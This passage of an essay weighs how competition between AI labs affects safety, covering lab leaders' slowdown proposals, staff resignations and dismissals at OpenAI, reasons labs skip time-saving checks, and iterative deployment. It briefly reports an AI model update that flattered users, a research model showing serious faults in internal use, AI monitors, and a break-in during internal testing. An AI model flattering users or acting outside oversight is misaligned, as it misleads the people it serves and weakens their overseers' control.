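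*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can also improve safety. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies soon become more interested in those practices. Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Competition for staff could favour safety in a way the race models leave out, but this is Anthropic's own account and outsiders can't easily measure the effect.

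Mowshowitz objects that a company racing to stay ahead pushes others to compete on capability as well as safety. He also suspects that some applicants praise Anthropic's practices to improve their chances of being hired, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits value.

### Resignations, dismissals and a closed team at OpenAI

OpenAI has disbanded its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks from AI, and given the work to other groups. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-written summary of news reports, links the decision to concerns about weaker oversight as the company prepares to go public. The change could weaken OpenAI's checks if nobody is now responsible for looking at the risks as a whole, which was part of the problem before the Hugging Face break-in. It could also help, since DORA found that teams tend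 to deliver faster when colleagues check the work than when outsiders do. The outcome depends on whether the new groups have the time and authority to stop a release.

David Robinson's resignation is more direct evidence about the pressure to launch. Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 launches. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) describes Robinson's essay in The Atlantic, which argues that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next without enough care. Robinson thinks new rules and laws won't be enough and wants a culture closer to that of a nuclear power plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson saw the launches from inside, but may remember the worst of them most clearly so soon after resigning in protest.

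Days after Robinson's essay, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

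Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and neither shows that competition caused the dismissals. The dismissals could still affect safety if other employees become afraid to report problems, as the three researchers fear. OpenAI could reduce that risk by making clear what staff may tell an evaluator and whom they should ask when unsure.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Altman quickly agreed, and Musk endorsed the proposal. By the end of the day, the four biggest labs had backed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

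This is what the race models predict. A lab that won't go from 0.5 to 0.8 alone may sincerely want a rule that makes everyone do it. A leading company also has a selfish reason to support a slowdown, which could help it keep its lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the proposal, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

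Calling for a slowdown commits a company to very little, so the steps it takes on its own are better evidence of its motives. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees whether or not other companies did, and has since begun working with them. Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators access too. These steps also make later cooperation easier, because outsiders can report whether a company is keeping its commitments.

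Governments could make a slowdown binding, but President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. Amodei also wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, but thinks the United States can slow down safely if it limits exports of advanced chips. His proposed law would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. A national law would help American labs trust one another, but foreign rivals would still be free to go faster.

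### Why labs neglect checks that would save them time

Competition gives labs reason to use any safety procedure that saves time, but companies often overlook such savings. A quarter of the teams in DORA's 2024 survey were in the group with both the slowest delivery and the most failures. OpenAI already had AI monitors in July 2026 but did not run them on the hacking tests that led to a two-week pause.

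Launch deadlines are one likely reason for labs to skip safety checks that would save time overall. A check takes time before a launch and usually saves time after it, often for a different team. If a four-day check would prevent eight days of repairs next month, a manager with no slack before launch still sees only the four-day delay. Deadlines can also hinder work on better safety tests, as they did under Anthropic's old three-month schedule.

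Safety checks can also seem less useful than they are, because people notice when a false alarm stops their work but not when a monitor prevents a break-in. After a year without incidents, the monitor may look like a waste of money. A lab can partly correct this by recording near misses.

Labs also neglect checks that mainly benefit other people. This differs from a mistake about speed, because a lab may fully understand such a check and still decide not to run it.

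Finally, a lab may not have enough reviewers. A check that saves time when reviewers have spare capacity can waste time when they are almost fully busy, because queues then grow quickly. Hiring more reviewers would eventually solve the problem, but experts are scarce, and senior staff have to stop other work to train new hires. A lab that never has time for this training can stay short of reviewers for years, even though every team is losing time in the queue.

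### Trial and error as a safety method

Robinson argues that fixing problems as they appear will fail once AI agents can act on their own. Supporters of iterative deployment, in which a lab releases models in steps and learns from each release, think real use helps make AI safer.

They argue that nobody can predict everything people will do with a model, or everything it will do for them. OpenAI's tests did not reveal how much GPT-4o's 2025 update flattered people, but users noticed within days. Its long-running research model showed serious faults only during limited internal use, and staff turned those incidents into new tests. Frequent releases also give the public and governments time to adapt. A lab that kept its models private for two years would then release two years of changes at once, and the evidence on batch size suggests the faults would be harder to trace.

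This works well if people notice harm quickly and the lab can undo it. Askell and colleagues warn that a "wait and see" strategy exposes customers and the public to failures that may be irreversible, and that such failures become more likely as people rely on AI for more important tasks. For example, withdrawing a chatbot stops it from flattering users but doesn't undo an attack it has already helped someone carry out.

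Learning also has to keep up with capability. Suppose the first release has a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, and the lessons from each release reduce the risk of the next by 20 per cent. If greater capability raises the risk by 10 per cent each time, each release has

0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88

times the risk of the one before. The total risk over all future releases is then about 8 per cent. If capability raises the risk by 30 per cent each time, the multiplier is 1.04, and each release is more dangerous than the last no matter how many lessons the lab learns. These numbers are invented, but they explain how someone can support both iterative deployment and a slower pace. Amodei wants capabilities to grow more slowly for a similar reason.

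Labs can also learn from use through a staged release, with a few users and close monitoring. This teaches them many of the same things as a wide release and limits the harm from a mistake. Even a staged release requires careful preparation, since the break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test.
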